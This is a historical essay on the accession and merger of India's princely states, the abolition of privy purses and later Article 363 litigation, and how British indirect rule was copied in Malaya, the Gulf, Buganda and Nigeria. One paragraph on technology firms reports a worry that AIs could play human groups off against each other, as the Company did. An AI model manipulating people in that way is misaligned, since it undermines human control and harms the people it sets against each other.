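The third version dealt with Rau's worry about petty rulers and the death penalty. Rulers could no longer bargain for individual limits, as they had before the war. Every ruler in a class signed the same text, and Menon's department made those who attached conditions withdraw them.

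The government offered rulers a standstill agreement along with the instrument. It would continue existing arrangements on matters such as customs, currency and railways until the two sides made new ones. Many rulers wanted to sign this and put off accession, but on 1 August the government announced that it would make standstill agreements only with rulers who acceded. A ruler who refused would therefore have very little guarantee of trade or transport across his borders from 15 August.

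Mountbatten also applied pressure in person. At a reception on 28 July his aides brought undecided rulers to him one at a time. He passed each ruler to Menon, who walked him across the room to Patel in full view of the other guests. Menon compared it to canvassing voters outside a polling station.

Travancore's diwan, Sir C. P. Ramaswami Aiyar, had announced in June that the state would be independent. Travancore had a coastline and drew nearly half its revenue from customs and other trade duties, so its claim to independence was more practical than most. Menon and Mountbatten persuaded him in July that accession was inevitable, and he went home to consult the maharaja. An attacker wounded him there, and the maharaja accepted accession by telegram. Menon's account emphasises the talks in Delhi. *Constitutional Relations Between Britain and India*, the British government's edition of its own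 records, gives more weight to pressure from the local states' people's movement, which had threatened direct action from 1 August.

Jodhpur was a mainly Hindu state with a Hindu ruler, but it bordered Pakistan. Menon heard that Jinnah had given the young maharaja a signed blank sheet and told him to fill in his own conditions. Mountbatten told the maharaja that he could legally join Pakistan but that doing so would probably cause religious violence in his state. Menon conceded some of the maharaja's demands in a letter, and the maharaja signed the accession to India. When Mountbatten left the room, the maharaja pointed a revolver at Menon and said he would not accept Menon's dictation, and Menon told him to stop behaving like a child.

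The Nawab of Bhopal, a Muslim ruling mostly Hindu subjects, refused to accede until August, when he signed on condition that India keep it secret for ten days after independence. He wrote to Patel that he had "conceded defeat". By 15 August almost every state next to India had acceded. The main exceptions were Junagadh, Hyderabad and Kashmir, where the ruler and most of his subjects had different religions. The ruler's legal right to choose a dominion therefore conflicted with the principle on which the British had partitioned the provinces.

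### Junagadh

Junagadh, a state of 3,337 square miles on the coast of Kathiawar, had a Muslim nawab and about 670,000 people, more than 80 per cent of them Hindu. Other states surrounded it on land, and its port of Veraval was about 300 miles by sea from Karachi. In April 1947 its government denied that it was thinking of joining Pakistan. The next month Sir Shah Nawaz Bhutto, a Muslim League politician from Karachi, took over as diwan. According to a letter by Bhutto that India later obtained, Jinnah advised in July that Junagadh should "keep out under any circumstances until 15 August". Junagadh announced its accession to Pakistan on 15 August. India learned of this from the newspapers, and Pakistan accepted the accession in September.

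Pakistan's legal case rested on the Act, which left the choice to the ruler. Pakistan's prime minister, Liaquat Ali Khan, argued that the ruler did not have to consider geography or his subjects' religion. India answered that Junagadh was part of Kathiawar's economy, that Junagadh and states that had joined India had pieces of territory inside each other, and that Junagadh's people should decide in a plebiscite. These objections had moral and practical force, but the Act contained no such conditions, and Mountbatten had told the Maharaja of Jodhpur as much a few weeks earlier.

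India also relied on a ruler's signature when it helped. The Sheikh of Mangrol, a small Muslim-ruled state that Junagadh claimed as a vassal, signed an Instrument of Accession for Menon at Rajkot in September. He withdrew his accession almost at once, under pressure from Junagadh according to Menon, but the Indian government held him to it. India also accepted the accession of Babariawad, a group of 51 villages that Junagadh regarded as its own. When the nawab sent troops there, Patel called it aggression against India.

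India moved a brigade into Kathiawar and cut off supplies of coal and fuel. Congress politicians in Bombay proclaimed a provisional government of Junagadh on 25 September and began recruiting volunteers. By then, Menon writes, more than 100,000 Hindus had fled the state. Mountbatten suggested taking the dispute to the United Nations, but Patel did not want India to be the plaintiff. Late in October the nawab left for Karachi. Indian troops occupied Mangrol and Babariawad on 1 November, and on 9 November they entered Junagadh at the request of Bhutto, whose government had run out of money and support. Pakistan protested that Junagadh was now Pakistani territory and that Bhutto had no right to hand it over.

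In Junagadh's plebiscite on 20 February 1948, 190,779 people voted for India and 91 for Pakistan. Nearly a fifth of the population was Muslim, so such a lopsided result, under Indian occupation, is weak evidence of what Muslims wanted. But there is no serious doubt that most of Junagadh's people wanted to join India, and Menon reports that Bhutto himself had admitted this in private. Pakistan has never recognised the outcome, and the official map it issued in 2020 still included Junagadh.

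### Hyderabad

Osman Ali Khan, the Nizam whom Lord Reading had rebuked in 1926, still ruled Hyderabad. He was a Muslim, and more than four-fifths of his 16 million subjects were Hindus. In June 1947 his government announced that he would become independent when paramountcy lapsed. He had long claimed independence in everything but foreign affairs, and the Act now seemed to give him control of foreign affairs too. India replied that a landlocked state in the middle of its territory, lying across the routes between north and south, could not be a foreign country.

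Mountbatten extended the deadline for Hyderabad by two months, and Patel broke his own rule by allowing a standstill agreement without accession. The Nizam's council had approved a draft in October, but after a crowd surrounded the negotiators' houses, the Nizam replaced them with less flexible men. The crowd came from the Ittehad-ul-Muslimeen, a party that wanted to preserve Muslim rule, and its armed volunteers, the Razakars. Their leader, Kasim Razvi, taunted Patel for making threats against Hyderabad when he could not control little Junagadh.

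The agreement that the Nizam signed on 29 November 1947 continued the old arrangements for one year. It gave India no paramountcy and no right to send troops to keep order in the state, and it provided for arbitration of disputes. Each side soon accused the other of breaking it. India complained that Hyderabad had lent Pakistan 20 crore rupees (200 million), restricted Indian currency and let the Razakars terrorise Hindus. Hyderabad complained that India was blockading it and withholding arms. The Nizam's government was also losing control of much of the Telangana countryside to a communist-led peasant revolt. In June 1948 the Nizam rejected a final set of terms, which included a plebiscite, and in August he appealed to the United Nations Security Council.

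The Indian army invaded on 13 September 1948, and the Nizam's forces gave up within five days. The government called the invasion a "police action", which assumed that Hyderabad was already part of India. This was legally doubtful, because the Nizam had not acceded and India had expressly disclaimed the necessary powers in the standstill agreement. The Security Council never decided whether Hyderabad had been independent enough to bring a complaint, and the Nizam withdrew his appeal after the surrender. India had a better argument in the Razakars' violence, which the Nizam could not or would not stop, but India had offered to settle disputes by arbitration and invaded instead.

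Indian accounts put the deaths in the fighting at between about 800 and a little over 3,000, nearly all on Hyderabad's side. Many more people died in massacres of Muslims during and after the invasion. Nehru sent a small mission under Pandit Sunderlal, a Congressman, to investigate. It toured the state late in 1948 and gave "a very conservative estimate" of 27,000 to 40,000 dead. It blamed mainly local Hindus, but also found that Indian soldiers had encouraged and sometimes joined in the looting and killing. The government did not publish the report, which remained unavailable to the public for decades. In 1950 the scholar Wilfred Cantwell Smith mentioned a widely believed figure of 50,000 and estimates by "responsible observers" of up to 200,000.

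The Sunderlal figure is the best of these. The mission could not count bodies across the whole state, but it questioned people in the affected districts, and its members had no reason to exaggerate a massacre under a government they supported. No comparable inquiry supports the figure of 200,000. The Nizam stayed on as a figurehead under a military governor. He never signed an Instrument of Accession, but in November 1949 he issued a proclamation accepting India's new constitution for his state.

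### Kashmir

In Jammu and Kashmir a Hindu maharaja, Hari Singh, ruled about four million people, some 77 per cent of them Muslim. The state bordered both dominions, so geography did not settle the question of accession as it did in Junagadh. Mountbatten visited Hari Singh in the summer of 1947 and urged him to join one dominion or the other, but the maharaja put off the decision. Pakistan agreed to a standstill arrangement with him in August, but India did not sign one.

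In the following weeks Muslims in the western district of Poonch rebelled against the maharaja, and violence spread through Jammu, where his troops took part in killing Muslims. On 22 October several thousand Pashtun tribesmen from Pakistan's frontier province invaded Kashmir, with help from Pakistani officials and officers. They looted the town of Baramulla and advanced on the capital, Srinagar. The maharaja fled to Jammu and asked India for troops. His Instrument of Accession is dated 26 October. Mountbatten, now governor-general of India, accepted it the next day, and Indian soldiers flew into Srinagar that morning. In his reply Mountbatten wrote that once the invaders had gone and order had returned, the people should settle the question of accession.

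India holds that the maharaja had the same right to accede as any other ruler, that he used it, and that the accession is final. It regards the tribal invasion as Pakistani aggression. It accepts that it offered a plebiscite, but says that Pakistan never met the first condition in the Security Council commission's resolution of August 1948, which was to withdraw its forces. It adds that Kashmir's elected constituent assembly confirmed the accession in 1954.

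Pakistan holds that the accession was invalid. The maharaja had a standstill agreement with Pakistan, had lost control of much of his state to a revolt by his own subjects, and had fled his capital by the time he signed. Pakistan argues that a Muslim-majority territory on its border should have gone to it under the principle of partition, and that the people have never had the vote that India and the United Nations promised them. It says it could not safely withdraw its forces first without firm assurances about Indian troops. Some historians, notably Alastair Lamb, have argued that the maharaja signed only on 27 October, after the soldiers had landed. This would contradict India's official account but would matter little, because he had asked for the troops himself.

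In Kashmir, each government used the argument it had rejected in Junagadh. India relied on the ruler's signature, and Pakistan on the religion of his subjects. India was a little more consistent because it offered a plebiscite in both places, but it held one only in Junagadh, where it was certain to win. A ceasefire on 1 January 1949 left Pakistan with roughly a third of Kashmir and India with the rest, including the Kashmir valley.

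The maharaja had ceded only defence, external affairs and communications, and Article 370 of India's constitution of 1950 required the state's agreement before the central government could take further powers. Over the years the government obtained a great many. In August 2019 it ended the state's special status, and Parliament split the state into two Union Territories, which Delhi controls more closely than a full state. The Supreme Court upheld the end of special status in 2023. Jammu and Kashmir has had an elected government again since October 2024, but its chief minister, Omar Abdullah, has no authority over the police, as he complained in a speech reported in *'Where has our state gone?'* (Wani, 2026). On 30 November 2026 the home minister, Amit Shah, promised to restore statehood when conditions were right but gave no date, according to *Shah reiterates commitment to restore J&K statehood,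 says promise will be fulfilled* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

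## Merger, privy purses and their abolition, 1947 to 2026

Under the three-subject Instrument of Accession of August 1947, a ruler also did not commit himself to accepting any future constitution. In Orissa these terms lasted four months. By January 1950 every state except Hyderabad, Mysore and Kashmir had been absorbed into a province, a new union of states or a territory run from Delhi. Only Kashmir's accession was still limited to the three subjects.

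### How the states disappeared

Many states were too small to run a modern government, and some rulers could not keep order without British help. In November 1947 the Orissa government, with Delhi's approval, took over Nilgiri, a small state in revolt. The next month Patel and Menon went to Cuttack and asked the other Orissa rulers to hand over their governments altogether. According to Menon's history, Patel warned them that their subjects might drive them out, and that Delhi might then be unable to help. They signed, and the rulers of Chhattisgarh, to the west, did the same within days.

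To merge a state into a neighbouring province, its ruler signed an agreement transferring all his governing powers to India. Where states were larger or lay close together, their rulers usually signed a covenant joining the states into a union, with a prince as its constitutional head, or Rajpramukh. In all, 216 states went into provinces, 275 into unions and 61 into centrally administered territories.

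The Punjab covenant of 5 May 1948 shows how much the rulers gave up. *Tikka Shatrujit Singh and Others v. Sukjit Singh and Another* (Mithal, 2026), a Supreme Court judgment on a property dispute in the Kapurthala family, quotes it at length. Eight rulers, including those of Patiala and Kapurthala, agreed to hand over their administrations by 20 August. Their new union took over all their powers of government, their states' assets and debts, and their soldiers. The union's head, the Rajpramukh, then had to sign a new Instrument of Accession to replace the eight old ones. It let India make laws on every federal and shared subject in the Government of India Act of 1935, except taxes. In November 1949 the unions accepted India's new constitution, and the exception for taxes ended.

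India had not broken the instruments of 1947, because the rulers had signed new agreements. But Mountbatten had promised them practical independence, and they could reasonably have expected the instruments to last.

### What the rulers received

In return, each ruler got a yearly privy purse, free of income tax. Under the Punjab covenant, the purse had to cover all his family's expenses, including residences and weddings, and would "neither be increased nor reduced for any reason whatsoever".

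The States Department usually calculated the purse from the state's average annual revenue. The ruler received 15 per cent of the first lakh, 10 per cent of the next four lakh and 7.5 per cent of the rest, up to a maximum of 10 lakh rupees. The ruler of a state with a revenue of 10 lakh would receive 92,500 rupees a year, and a ruler needed a revenue of about 131 lakh to reach the maximum. Eleven rulers got more than the maximum, though in most cases India promised the larger sum only for the lifetime of the ruler who had signed.

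| Ruler | Yearly purse (lakh rupees) |
|---|---|
| Hyderabad | 50 |
| Baroda | 26.5 |
| Mysore | 26 |
| Gwalior | 25 |
| Jaipur, Travancore | 18 each |
| Jodhpur | 17.5 |
| Patiala, Bikaner | 17 each |
| Indore | 15 |
| Bhopal | 11 |

The purses initially totalled about 580 lakh rupees a year, of which these eleven rulers received roughly two-fifths. At the low end, the talukdar of Katodia, in Kathiawar, received 192 rupees.

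The rulers also kept their titles and personal privileges, including their gun salutes. The Punjab covenant guaranteed succession to each throne "according to law and custom", although the rulers no longer governed their states. Each ruler kept his private property and had to list it in an inventory. If anyone disputed whether a palace belonged to him or to the state, a person nominated by the Indian government would decide, and nobody could raise such a dispute after June 1949.

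### The constitutional guarantees

Article 291 of the 1950 constitution charged the promised purses to the central government's main account, so Parliament did not have to vote the money every year. Article 362 required legislatures and governments to pay due regard to the guarantees of the rulers' personal rights, privileges and dignities, as the Supreme Court of India (2019) explained in a case about the Rampur family's estate. Article 366(22) defined a ruler as someone the President recognised as one.

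Article 363 then took most disputes about the promises away from the courts. It provided that "neither the Supreme Court nor any other court shall have jurisdiction" over a dispute arising from an agreement that a ruler had made with the government before 1950. Courts also could not hear disputes about rights under any part of the constitution "relating to" such an agreement. The only exception was that the President could ask the Supreme Court for an advisory opinion. The princes were used to this arrangement, since the British had also judged their own disputes with the states.

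India had a good reason for barring court challenges to the merger agreements under Article 363. Without the bar, any ruler who regretted his merger could have asked a court to undo it. The ruler of Seraikella, a small state that India had placed under Bihar, brought such a case, and in 1951 the Supreme Court held that it had no jurisdiction. But the rulers had already handed over their territory, treasuries and troops, while India had yet to pay most of what it owed them. Article 363 therefore protected what India had received from legal challenge and also made it hard for anyone to compel India to pay.

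The covenant that formed Rajasthan in 1949 made Jaipur's ruler, Man Singh, Rajpramukh for life, but Parliament abolished the office in 1956. He could not enforce the covenant in any court.

### The abolition, 1967 to 1971

After the 1967 election, in which several princely families had supported opposition parties, the Congress party called for an end to the purses and privileges. In the Rajya Sabha (1968), Parliament's upper house, Banka Behary Das reminded members that former chief justice P. B. Gajendragadkar had "reacted violently" against the ex-rulers' privileges in a judgment. Under one such privilege, nobody could sue a former ruler without the central government's consent.

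The government introduced a constitutional amendment to abolish the privy purses in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, on 18 May 1970 (Lok Sabha 1970). P. K. Deo, the former ruler of Kalahandi in Orissa, opposed it as an original signatory of a covenant that he considered the basis of India's unification. Another member objected that Deo should not speak because he was a beneficiary, but the Speaker ruled that he had every right to.

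The amendment needed the support of two-thirds of those voting in each house. It passed the Lok Sabha but failed in the Rajya Sabha on 5 September, where the vote of 149 to 75 in favour was a third of a vote short of two-thirds.

The next day the President withdrew recognition from all the rulers at once. The legal database Casemine reproduces the one-sentence order sent to Madhav Rao Scindia of Gwalior, which directed that he "do cease to be recognised as the Ruler of Gwalior". The purses stopped immediately. The government had used its power over recognition to end payments that Parliament had just refused to abolish.

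Scindia and other rulers went to the Supreme Court. On 15 December nine of its eleven judges ruled in their favour, holding that the President could recognise a successor or withdraw recognition from an individual for good reason, but could not use that power to abolish rulers as a class. The government had also argued that its power came from paramountcy. Shah (1970), in *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India*, found it hard to imagine a democratic republic using a power inherited from an empire against its own citizens.

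Article 363 also barred disputes under constitutional provisions "relating to" the covenants. The majority held that the rulers were claiming the purses under Article 291, whose main purpose was to charge the money to public revenue, and that this article mentioned the covenants only to identify the sums. It is hard to see why an article guaranteeing payments promised in the covenants did not relate to them, and the two dissenting judges thought that it did. The majority's argument about the President was stronger, since a power to say who holds a position does not obviously include a power to abolish it.

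Prime Minister Indira Gandhi called an early election, and in March 1971 Congress won 352 of the 518 contested seats in the Lok Sabha, just over two-thirds. In her statement of reasons for *The Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Act, 1971*, she said that the purses and privileges had no place in "an egalitarian social order". The Act became law on 28 December 1971. It repealed Articles 291 and 362, left Article 363 in place, and inserted Article 363A, which ended recognition of the rulers and extinguished every right and liability connected with the purses.

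Former rulers challenged the amendment. By then the Supreme Court had established that Parliament could not amend away the constitution's "basic structure", and the rulers argued that this structure included the promises on which the country had been united. Pandian (1993) rejected this argument in the main judgment in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao vs. Union of India*. All five judges upheld the amendment, finding that the constitution kept its identity without the purses and that permanent privileges for former rulers did not fit a republic of equal citizens.

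### Should India have kept paying?

Patel had defended the purses to the Constituent Assembly in October 1949 as payment for the rulers' surrender of power, and had said that failing to honour them would be a breach of faith. By 1970 the payments had fallen to about 480 lakh rupees a year, far less than one per cent of central government spending, and they would have kept falling as the rulers with the largest purses died.

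Supporters of abolition answered that a country with so much poverty should not pay some families for ever because of their birth. The rulers' subjects had also never agreed to the bargain. Their taxes had provided the revenue on which the States Department based each purse, and few had ever been able to vote on how a ruler spent that revenue.

Abolition did not ruin the richest princes, who kept palaces, land and investments. Man Singh had turned one of his palaces in Jaipur into a hotel in the 1950s. Prices had roughly doubled since 1950 while the purses stayed fixed, so the payments had already lost about half their value. Minor rulers with few other assets depended more on the purses.

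The argument from equality is convincing against the titles and legal immunities, which placed some citizens above others, but weaker against the purses. A government that borrows from rich people also pays them income that others do not receive, and their wealth is not a fair reason to stop paying. India could have abolished the privileges at once and paid each purse until the recipient died, at little cost. The Act gave the princes nothing in place of the purses, so it broke the agreement even though Parliament had the legal power to pass it.

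The princes could do little to stop the abolition. In July 1947 India had needed hundreds of rulers to sign within weeks, and each had a legal right to refuse. Each also had his own police and revenue, and a few had an army or an offer from Pakistan. The merger agreements took all of this away. By 1970 the princes were protected only by the two-thirds rule in Parliament and a favourable reading of Article 291. An election then gave the government its two-thirds majority, and Parliament repealed the article. The princes were much more successful in keeping the property they had received at the time of merger, because India would have had to take it back from them.

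### Article 363 in 2025 and 2026

That property is now the main subject of litigation. Jaipur's 1949 inventory lists the City Palace as family property, but assigns the Town Hall and another building there to the Rajasthan government "for official use, and to be maintained by the Government". The Town Hall housed the state assembly until the early 2000s, and in 2022 the government decided to turn it into a museum. The family sued for it and asked for one crore rupees a month for its occupation. It also sued over the old police headquarters and over the accounts offices and treasury, and a family museum trust sued over a fourth property. One of the plaintiffs, Diya Kumari, is Rajasthan's deputy chief minister.

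In April 2025 the Rajasthan High Court rejected all four suits under Article 363. In *State Of Rajasthan vs Maharaja Sawai Mansingh Second Museum Trust*, Jain (2025) held that the heirs own the buildings but cannot demand possession or rent. The state may occupy the buildings forever, but only for official purposes, and may not develop them commercially, even in partnership with the family.

This reasoning goes further than Article 363 allows. If the court had no jurisdiction over a dispute arising from the covenant, it could hardly decide how long the covenant let the government stay or what the government could do with the buildings. According to ThePrint, the family says the government received the Town Hall only until it moved to a more suitable building, but the clause the court quotes contains no time limit.

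The family appealed, arguing that it was enforcing an ordinary owner's rights and that the 1970 judgment requires courts to read Article 363 narrowly. On 2 June 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but refused to suspend the High Court's ruling, as Lokmat Times' *SC issues notice in Jaipur Town Hall dispute* (2025) reported. Daily Excelsior's *SC agrees to hear Jaipur Royals plea on historic covenants* adds that the judges were willing to consider whether Article 363 still applies now that Article 362 has been repealed. The repeal alone is a poor argument for the family, because Parliament repealed two neighbouring articles in 1971 and chose to keep Article 363. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

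In November 2026 the same High Court judge ruled for the family in a dispute over Rajmahal Palace, also in Jaipur. The government relied on a 1958 land record that named it as owner, and argued that the "Princess House" in the covenant was a different bungalow. Prokerala's *Rajasthan HC upholds former royal family's ownership of Rajmahal Palace in Jaipur* (2026) reports that the judge found the land record inconclusive and stressed the covenant's importance in deciding ownership. A covenant can therefore help a family prove ownership even where Article 363 bars the family from enforcing it.

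The courts have also disagreed about titles. Deccan Herald (2025) reported that in October 2025 a Rajasthan judge told other members of the Jaipur family to remove "Maharaj" and "Princess" from a house-tax case or have it dismissed. The titles stayed in the Rajmahal case, in line with an earlier High Court ruling.

The old rules of succession have partly survived. In the Rampur case of 2019, the Supreme Court held that the throne passed to one heir but that the ruler's private property did not automatically go with it. But the Hindu Succession Act of 1956 exempts an estate from its normal rules if a ruler's covenant with the government leaves the estate to a single heir. Gangajaliwale (2026) reports in *26th Constitutional Amendment Abolishing Privy Purses Doesn't Alter Succession Law* that the Karnataka High Court upheld this exemption in August 2026. Parliament had removed the covenants'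 guarantees from the constitution in 1971 but had never repealed the exemption.

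## How the Indian system was copied and cited elsewhere

From 1874 Britain posted Residents or similar officers beside rulers in Malaya and Africa, much as the Company had done in India a century earlier. Fisher argues in *Indirect Rule in the British Empire* that the princely states were the "conscious model" for this. He says officials in the field and politicians in London used the Indian example to justify expansion, and hoped to gain territory without the expense and trouble of annexing it. Ramusack is more careful and writes only that the Indian system "reputedly" provided a model.

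Indirect rule was never the usual way to run a British colony. *Exhalted Order*, a thesis on Muslim princes in the empire, points out that even in India the British ruled directly more often than through princes. It asks why they chose variants of the Indian system for Malaya, Egypt, the Persian Gulf, Zanzibar and Northern Nigeria in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. Part of its answer is that the British considered such states "oriental" and believed they needed a special form of government. All five places had Muslim rulers, which fits this explanation, but the British also kept the Christian king of Buganda, in East Africa, on his throne.

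### Malaya

The government in Calcutta controlled Penang, Malacca and Singapore until 1867, when the Colonial Office took them over. By the early 1870s, rival groups of Chinese miners were fighting over the tin fields of the nearby Malay state of Perak, and the Malay chiefs disagreed about who should be sultan. In August 1873 the colonial secretary, Lord Kimberley, considered sending British officers to the Malay courts, whom he compared to "the Residents of the Courts of independent Rajas in India". Fisher quotes his suggestion from a later book by the colonial governor Frederick Lugard.

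This is the best evidence for Fisher's claim. But it also suggests that Kimberley had a rather old-fashioned idea of the Indian system, since by 1873 no raja with a Resident was independent in any ordinary sense.

In January 1874 Sir Andrew Clarke, the governor at Singapore, met some of the Perak chiefs off the island of Pangkor. In the Pangkor Engagement he recognised one claimant, Abdullah, as sultan and pensioned off the other, who was absent. Abdullah agreed to receive a Resident whose advice "must be asked and acted upon" on everything except Malay religion and custom. The Resident would also advise on the collection and control of all revenue, and Perak would pay for him before it paid for anything else.

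Few Indian rulers had promised so much. The maharaja of Mysore accepted a similar duty, but only in 1881, seven years after Pangkor.

The first Resident, James Birch, set out to replace the river tolls, the chiefs' main income, with taxes that his own officials would collect. In November 1875 Birch was posting notices of the new arrangements at a village on the Perak river when the local chief's men killed him. Britain sent troops, some of them from India, and later exiled Abdullah to the Seychelles. London then insisted that Residents should only advise.

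Hugh Low, Resident from 1877 to 1889, achieved much more through tact. He set up a council where the Malay chiefs and Chinese businessmen could discuss new measures, and gave chiefs allowances or government posts to make up for their lost tolls. But Low's administration collected the taxes and ran the police, many of them Sikhs recruited from India. The British also chose who would reign after Abdullah.

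Indian rulers such as the Nizam and the Gaekwar still had their own governments, in which the Resident could interfere. In Perak, the Resident built the government, which gave the sultan an allowance. Fisher notes that the only comparable European system was the Dutch one in Java, where the Residents became magistrates. Regardless of what Kimberley had intended, the British Residents in Malaya moved partly in the same direction.

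### The Gulf

The Government of India itself ran British policy in the Persian Gulf, so the British did not have to copy the Indian system there. The Government's Resident at Bushire, on the Persian coast, belonged to the same service as the Residents at Hyderabad and Baroda. Starting in 1820, the Arab sheikhs had agreed to a series of truces to keep the peace at sea.

In March 1892 the sheikhs of the Trucial Coast, now the United Arab Emirates, each signed an exclusive agreement not to make agreements or correspond with any government except Britain's, admit another government's agent without British consent, or give up territory except to Britain. Bahrain signed similar terms. Britain turned down Sheikh Mubarak of Kuwait when he asked for protection in 1897, but in 1899 it became worried about Russian and German plans in the area and paid him 15,000 rupees for a promise not to admit foreign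 agents or give up land without its consent.

These promises resemble the diplomatic clauses of a subsidiary alliance, but they did not provide for a subsidiary force. The sheikhs kept their own armed followers, and the British relied on warships. The sheikhs also kept their customs duties and their dues from the pearl fisheries. Britain had little to gain by taking over such poor country and mainly wanted to keep other powers away from the sea route to India.

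Ruling families in the Gulf usually settled their own successions, sometimes by murder, and the British then decided whether to recognise the winner. The British interfered much more in Bahrain, where they installed Sheikh Isa in 1869 and made him hand over power to his son in 1923. Fisher's definition of indirect rule requires control to be "determinative". On most of the Gulf coast before the First World War, British control shut out rivals but hardly met that standard. It lasted longer than in India, since Bahrain, Qatar and the Trucial sheikhdoms remained under British protection until 1971.

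### Buganda

Lugard was born in Madras and had served as an army officer in India. In December 1890 he reached Buganda, a kingdom on Lake Victoria, as an agent of the Imperial British East Africa Company, and got its kabaka, or king, to accept the company's protection. When the company ran short of money and prepared to leave, he returned to England to campaign against withdrawal. Wikipedia's *Frederick Lugard, 1st Baron Lugard* credits him with persuading the prime minister, William Gladstone, against it in 1892. Britain declared a protectorate over Buganda in 1894.

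Sir Harry Johnston made the lasting settlement, the Uganda Agreement, which he signed in March 1900. The British had installed the kabaka, Daudi Chwa, after his father rebelled. He was three years old, so his regents and chiefs signed for him. They bargained well, securing about 8,000 square miles of private land for roughly a thousand chiefs and other landowners, and a promise of salaries for the leading chiefs.

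Every household would pay a hut tax of three rupees (the Indian rupee was also East Africa's currency). The chiefs collected it, but the money went to the government of the whole Uganda Protectorate, which paid the kabaka an allowance of £1,500 a year. He could call up his subjects for military service only on British advice. Buganda's council would elect future kabakas from the royal family, subject to British approval. The agreement also gave the kabaka a salute of nine guns, the lowest hereditary salute in India.

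This settlement left Buganda's ruler with less money of his own than an Indian prince, but it gave his chiefs a written share in the government and the land. It also had some legal force. In 1953 the governor withdrew recognition from Daudi Chwa's son, Mutesa II, and deported him. The next year a judge in Uganda ruled that the article the governor had relied on did not justify this, and Mutesa returned in 1955. No Indian ruler ever got a court to examine his deposition by the British.

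### Northern Nigeria

Lugard became high commissioner of Northern Nigeria in 1900. Most of it belonged to the Sokoto Caliphate, a group of Muslim emirates with their own courts and tax collectors. His troops took Kano in February 1903 and Sokoto the following month. At Sokoto, he told the assembled chiefs that they had killed their old treaties with the British. He said the caliphate's founders had won by conquest the right to levy taxes and to make and remove kings, and that the British had now won it in the same way.

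Lugard appointed the emirs himself, and said that he would normally follow custom but could set it aside for good cause. The emirs could keep no army. They went on collecting taxes, at rates the British approved, and passed on a share that later settled at about half. At first they and their district heads lived on a percentage of what they collected. His successors replaced this with fixed salaries, paid from local treasuries that British officers supervised.

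Lugard had a small staff and depended on a grant from London, so he could hardly have governed the emirates without the emirs. In *The Dual Mandate in British Tropical Africa*, Lugard (1922) described the chiefs as an integral part of the machinery of the administration, and he did not regard them as allies. He listed deposing bad rulers, reorganising taxes and restricting firearms among the "acts of sovereignty" that British rule in Africa required. *Dual Mandate, Africa*, an encyclopedia article, describes the resulting "native authority" as a chief with his own treasury and courts inside the colonial system of local government.

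| State | Army | Taxes | Choice of ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyderabad, about 1900 | British garrison, plus the Nizam's own troops | The Nizam raised and kept them | Hereditary, with British recognition |
| Perak, after 1877 | Police under British officers | The Resident's officials raised them; the sultan had an allowance | The British chose from the royal family |
| Trucial sheikhdoms, 1892 | The sheikhs' followers on land; British warships at sea | The sheikhs raised and kept them | The ruling family, with British recognition |
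| Buganda, 1900 | The protectorate's troops | Chiefs collected them for the protectorate | The council elected him, with British approval |
| Northern Nigeria, after 1903 | The protectorate's troops | Emirs collected them and gave the British a share | The high commissioner appointed him |

### Was India the model?

The British knew they were imitating the Indian system. Besides Kimberley's suggestion, Fisher cites Lugard's correspondence from Uganda and notes that at least seven of the main figures in the British administration of Egypt had significant experience of India. One of them was Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer, who had been Lord Northbrook's private secretary when Northbrook deposed the Gaekwar of Baroda.

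*Indirect Rule*, another encyclopedia article, calls mid-nineteenth-century India an "anti-model". In this view, later administrators blamed aggressive British policies there for the revolt of 1857 and for creating a class of educated Indians who wanted government jobs, and they wanted to avoid both in Africa. This contradicts Fisher less than it seems to, because the administrators disliked the policies of Dalhousie and of British India. An official could admire the princely states because he thought direct rule had been a mistake. Canning had drawn much the same lesson when he decided to preserve the princes.

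The bigger difficulty for Fisher is how much the system changed outside India. Most officials copied the title of Resident, the idea of governing by advice, and the expectation that the ruler's subjects would pay for it. In Africa they dropped the idea that the ruler had a separate state. The British needed some excuse, however thin, to apply their own laws in a princely state. But the government could legislate for Lugard's emirs as it liked, and dismissing an emir was closer to dismissing a senior official than to deposing an ally.

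Lugard compared Africa with British India when he wrote about self-government. He observed that Britain, after many generations of rule, was only now "tentatively seeking" to give Indians a measure of self-government, and argued that the Colonial Office should go even more slowly with Africans. The comparison did not fit princely states such as Hyderabad and Travancore, which already had governments of their own.

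Fisher is therefore right about where the idea came from, but "model" is too strong a word for Northern Nigeria. It fits the Gulf, where the same department did the work, and Malaya when Kimberley wrote his minute. Lugard's system had more in common with the terms the British imposed on Mysore in 1881 than with the treaties they negotiated with Hyderabad. Even the maharaja of Mysore kept more than the emirs did, since he had an army and the revenue left after he had paid the British.

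### The Company in arguments about technology firms

Recent writers on technology firms have been more interested in the Company than in the princes. In *The AI Raj* (2025), which the blog (Roughly) Daily quotes at length, Allison Stanger compares AI companies taking over public functions with the Company's rise from its 1600 charter to its acquisition of the Bengal revenues in 1765. Stanger gives the right dates but calls the change too gradual for most people to notice, even though the Company won those revenues by fighting at Plassey and Buxar.

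William Dalrymple's 2026 essay, reprinted in DT Next as *how the worlds most powerful company was dismantled*, concentrates on the Company's lobbying and Parliament's eventual success in controlling it. His account is largely accurate, but he writes that the Company answered only to its shareholders, when ministers had supervised it from 1784.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*, worries that AIs could play human groups off against each other, as the Company did with Indian provinces. The Company did exploit such rivalries, but not always successfully. Hyderabad, the Marathas and Mysore combined against it in 1780, and Lowy Institute's *book review original corporate raiders* argues that they would have won if they had stayed united.

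## Long-run development in princely and directly ruled districts

When Dalhousie annexed Satara, he believed its people would be safer under British officials than under an unknown boy. Economists have since tried to find out whether people did better under direct rule by comparing modern Indian districts that were once in British India with those once in princely states. From 1950 nearly all of these districts had the same constitution and legal system, so lasting differences between them may come from how they were governed before. These studies cannot show how India would have developed without the British, since the princes were under British supremacy too.

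### Why a simple comparison misleads

*Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer, 2010) covers 415 districts in 17 of India's larger states, including 269 that the British had ruled directly. The directly ruled districts averaged 1,503 millimetres of rain a year, compared with 1,079 in the princely districts, and had less barren land. Between 1956 and 1987, their farmers also irrigated more of their fields and used more fertiliser. Their crop yields were about 24 per cent higher, even after Iyer allowed for rainfall, soil and other geography.

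Land revenue was the government's largest source of income, so the British had good reason to annex fertile country and leave poorer land to the princes. Fertile districts would probably have had higher yields whoever governed them, so British rule should not get credit for all of the difference between directly ruled and princely districts.

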